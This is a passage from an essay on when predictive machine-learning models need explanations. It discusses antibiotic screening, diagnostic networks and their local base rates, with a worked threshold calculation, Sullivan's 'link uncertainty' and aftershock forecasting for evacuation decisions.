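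The rationales helped guide the search, though the scores had already narrowed the set of candidates. Of the 283 compounds the team tested, active ones were more common in the classes that the rationales defined. One class worked against MRSA, a strain of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics, including in infected mice. This suggests that the rationales captured something real about the chemistry. It is weaker evidence that they faithfully describe how the network scores a whole molecule, because a fragment by itself may be unlike anything in the training data.

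The rationales didn't show how the compounds kill bacteria, so the team had to find out in the laboratory, as it had for halicin. Wong says in the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* that there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds, like halicin, disrupt the gradient across the bacterial membrane.

The rationales gave chemists a way to extend the result. If they know which part of a molecule matters, they can keep it and vary the rest to make the drug safer or more potent. If they have only a score, they have to run each variation through the network, which becomes less reliable as the variations differ more from its training data.

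### The case for asking why

A network's accuracy may not carry over to other hospitals, even within one city, whereas a drug's benefit in a trial usually does. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics of London's view who make this point with a network that detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists did during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many photographs that it couldn't grade. A network that gave confident answers to bad photographs would be more dangerous, because its failure would be harder to see.

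Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can compare a patient with the people in the training data without any explanation of the answer. Doctors can do this for age or ethnicity, which appear in the records. But a new hospital differs from the old one in many ways, most of which won't matter. If researchers knew that a retinal network relied on colour, they would know to worry about a new camera. An explanation can therefore help people decide what to test, though the test provides stronger evidence.

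Others argue that patients have a moral right to know the reasons for a diagnosis. A patient who understands how a doctor reached a diagnosis may accept it more easily, and can object if the reasoning rests on a mistake. Blackman and Veerapen answer that patients already consent to treatment without such an explanation, since doctors often diagnose conditions whose cause nobody knows, or reach a diagnosis by ruling out everything else. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. But a doctor who rules out other diseases can say which ones and how, so patients can question that reasoning, which they can't do if all they have is a model's score.

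The case for requiring an explanation is stronger when somebody loses out, as when a hospital gives a scarce treatment to another patient. Knowing that the program is right 90% of the time is little help to a person who wants to appeal. Blackman and Veerapen accept that this rules out opaque systems that decide by themselves, but not those that advise a doctor, who can give her own reasons.

That safeguard may be weaker than they suppose. They cite a finding that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones as evidence that explanations don't reliably help doctors correct a program's errors. But if doctors can't recognise a bad prediction, giving them the final decision doesn't protect patients much either. A doctor who disagrees with an opaque program also can't tell whether it has detected something she missed or overlooked something she knows.

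### Evidence that links the model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan takes a position between these camps. She considers a model that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than its competitors but is harder to understand. In her view, scientists don't learn less from such a model just because it is harder to understand, since the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about.

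Two networks from earlier sections illustrate the idea, though they aren't her examples. Doctors know that pneumonia inflames the lungs and that inflammation shows up on an X-ray, so a network that detects pneumonia could at least be responding to the disease. Nobody has any evidence connecting a knee joint with refried beans. The two networks may be equally opaque, but people can learn much more about the world from the first, and printing every weight of the second wouldn't change that.

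In later work, Sullivan says that people still need to know the high-level features a model relies on, though not the details of its calculation. The pneumonia network shows why, because it could detect pneumonia from inflamed lungs but also relied on which hospital the image came from. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that when errors would be more serious, people need stronger outside evidence about the model and more transparency within it.

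Philosophers still disagree about how much understanding such models provide. According to Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), Sullivan holds that a model shows only how something could possibly work until the link between the model and the phenomenon is well supported. The acidity experiments provided that support for one claim about halicin, but they didn't show that the network had learned anything about bacterial membranes.

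### When a good record is enough

The disagreement is mostly about whether people can check an answer some other way, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the network will face conditions like those in its tests.

Molecule screening is the easiest case because the laboratory checks each molecule, and a wrong answer wastes a test. Unfamiliar chemistry lowers the success rate, but researchers see the drop as soon as they get the results. They can act on the score without an explanation as long as they are testing the molecule and not giving it to patients.

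A single diagnosis is a harder case. Suppose a network detects 90% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy people at two hospitals, but the disease is more common at one of them.

| Patients with the disease | Correct alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If *p* is the chance that the patient has the disease, B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one, treatment is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or

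p > H / (B + H).

If the benefit is four times the harm, doctors should treat when *p* is above 20%. They should therefore act on an alarm at the first hospital but not at the second. They can work this out from the network's record and the local frequency of the disease, without knowing how the network reached its answer.

An explanation could still change the decision for one patient. If a doctor at the first hospital learned that the network raised the alarm because of the lettering in the corner of the image, the alarm would no longer be evidence of disease. The chance of disease would return to 10%, and she shouldn't treat. But if the benefit of treating were 19 times the harm, the threshold for treating would be 5%, and she should treat whether the chance was 50% or 10%. So an explanation is worth waiting for only if it is faithful and could move the chance across the threshold. A biopsy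 would often be a better way than a saliency map to find out whether the patient has the disease.

The aftershock network becomes a hard case if officials use it to decide whether to evacuate a town. Duede doesn't object to scientists using its predictions to improve a theory, because they have time to test the theory on other earthquakes. The officials have perhaps a few hours. The network's AUC of 0.85 measures how well it ranks places, not how likely an aftershock is in this town. Large earthquakes are rare, so the officials have few past cases to judge by, and the next one may not resemble those. An unnecessary evacuation is expensive, but failing to order a necessary one could kill people.

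Here the officials have good reason to want an explanation. The three stress quantities might provide part of one, since seismologists can calculate them for the area around the town and check whether the forecast makes physical sense. But researchers chose those quantities because they matched the network's predictions, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. If the officials can't get anything better in time, they can still use the forecast where a mistake would do little harm, for example to decide which bridges to inspect first.
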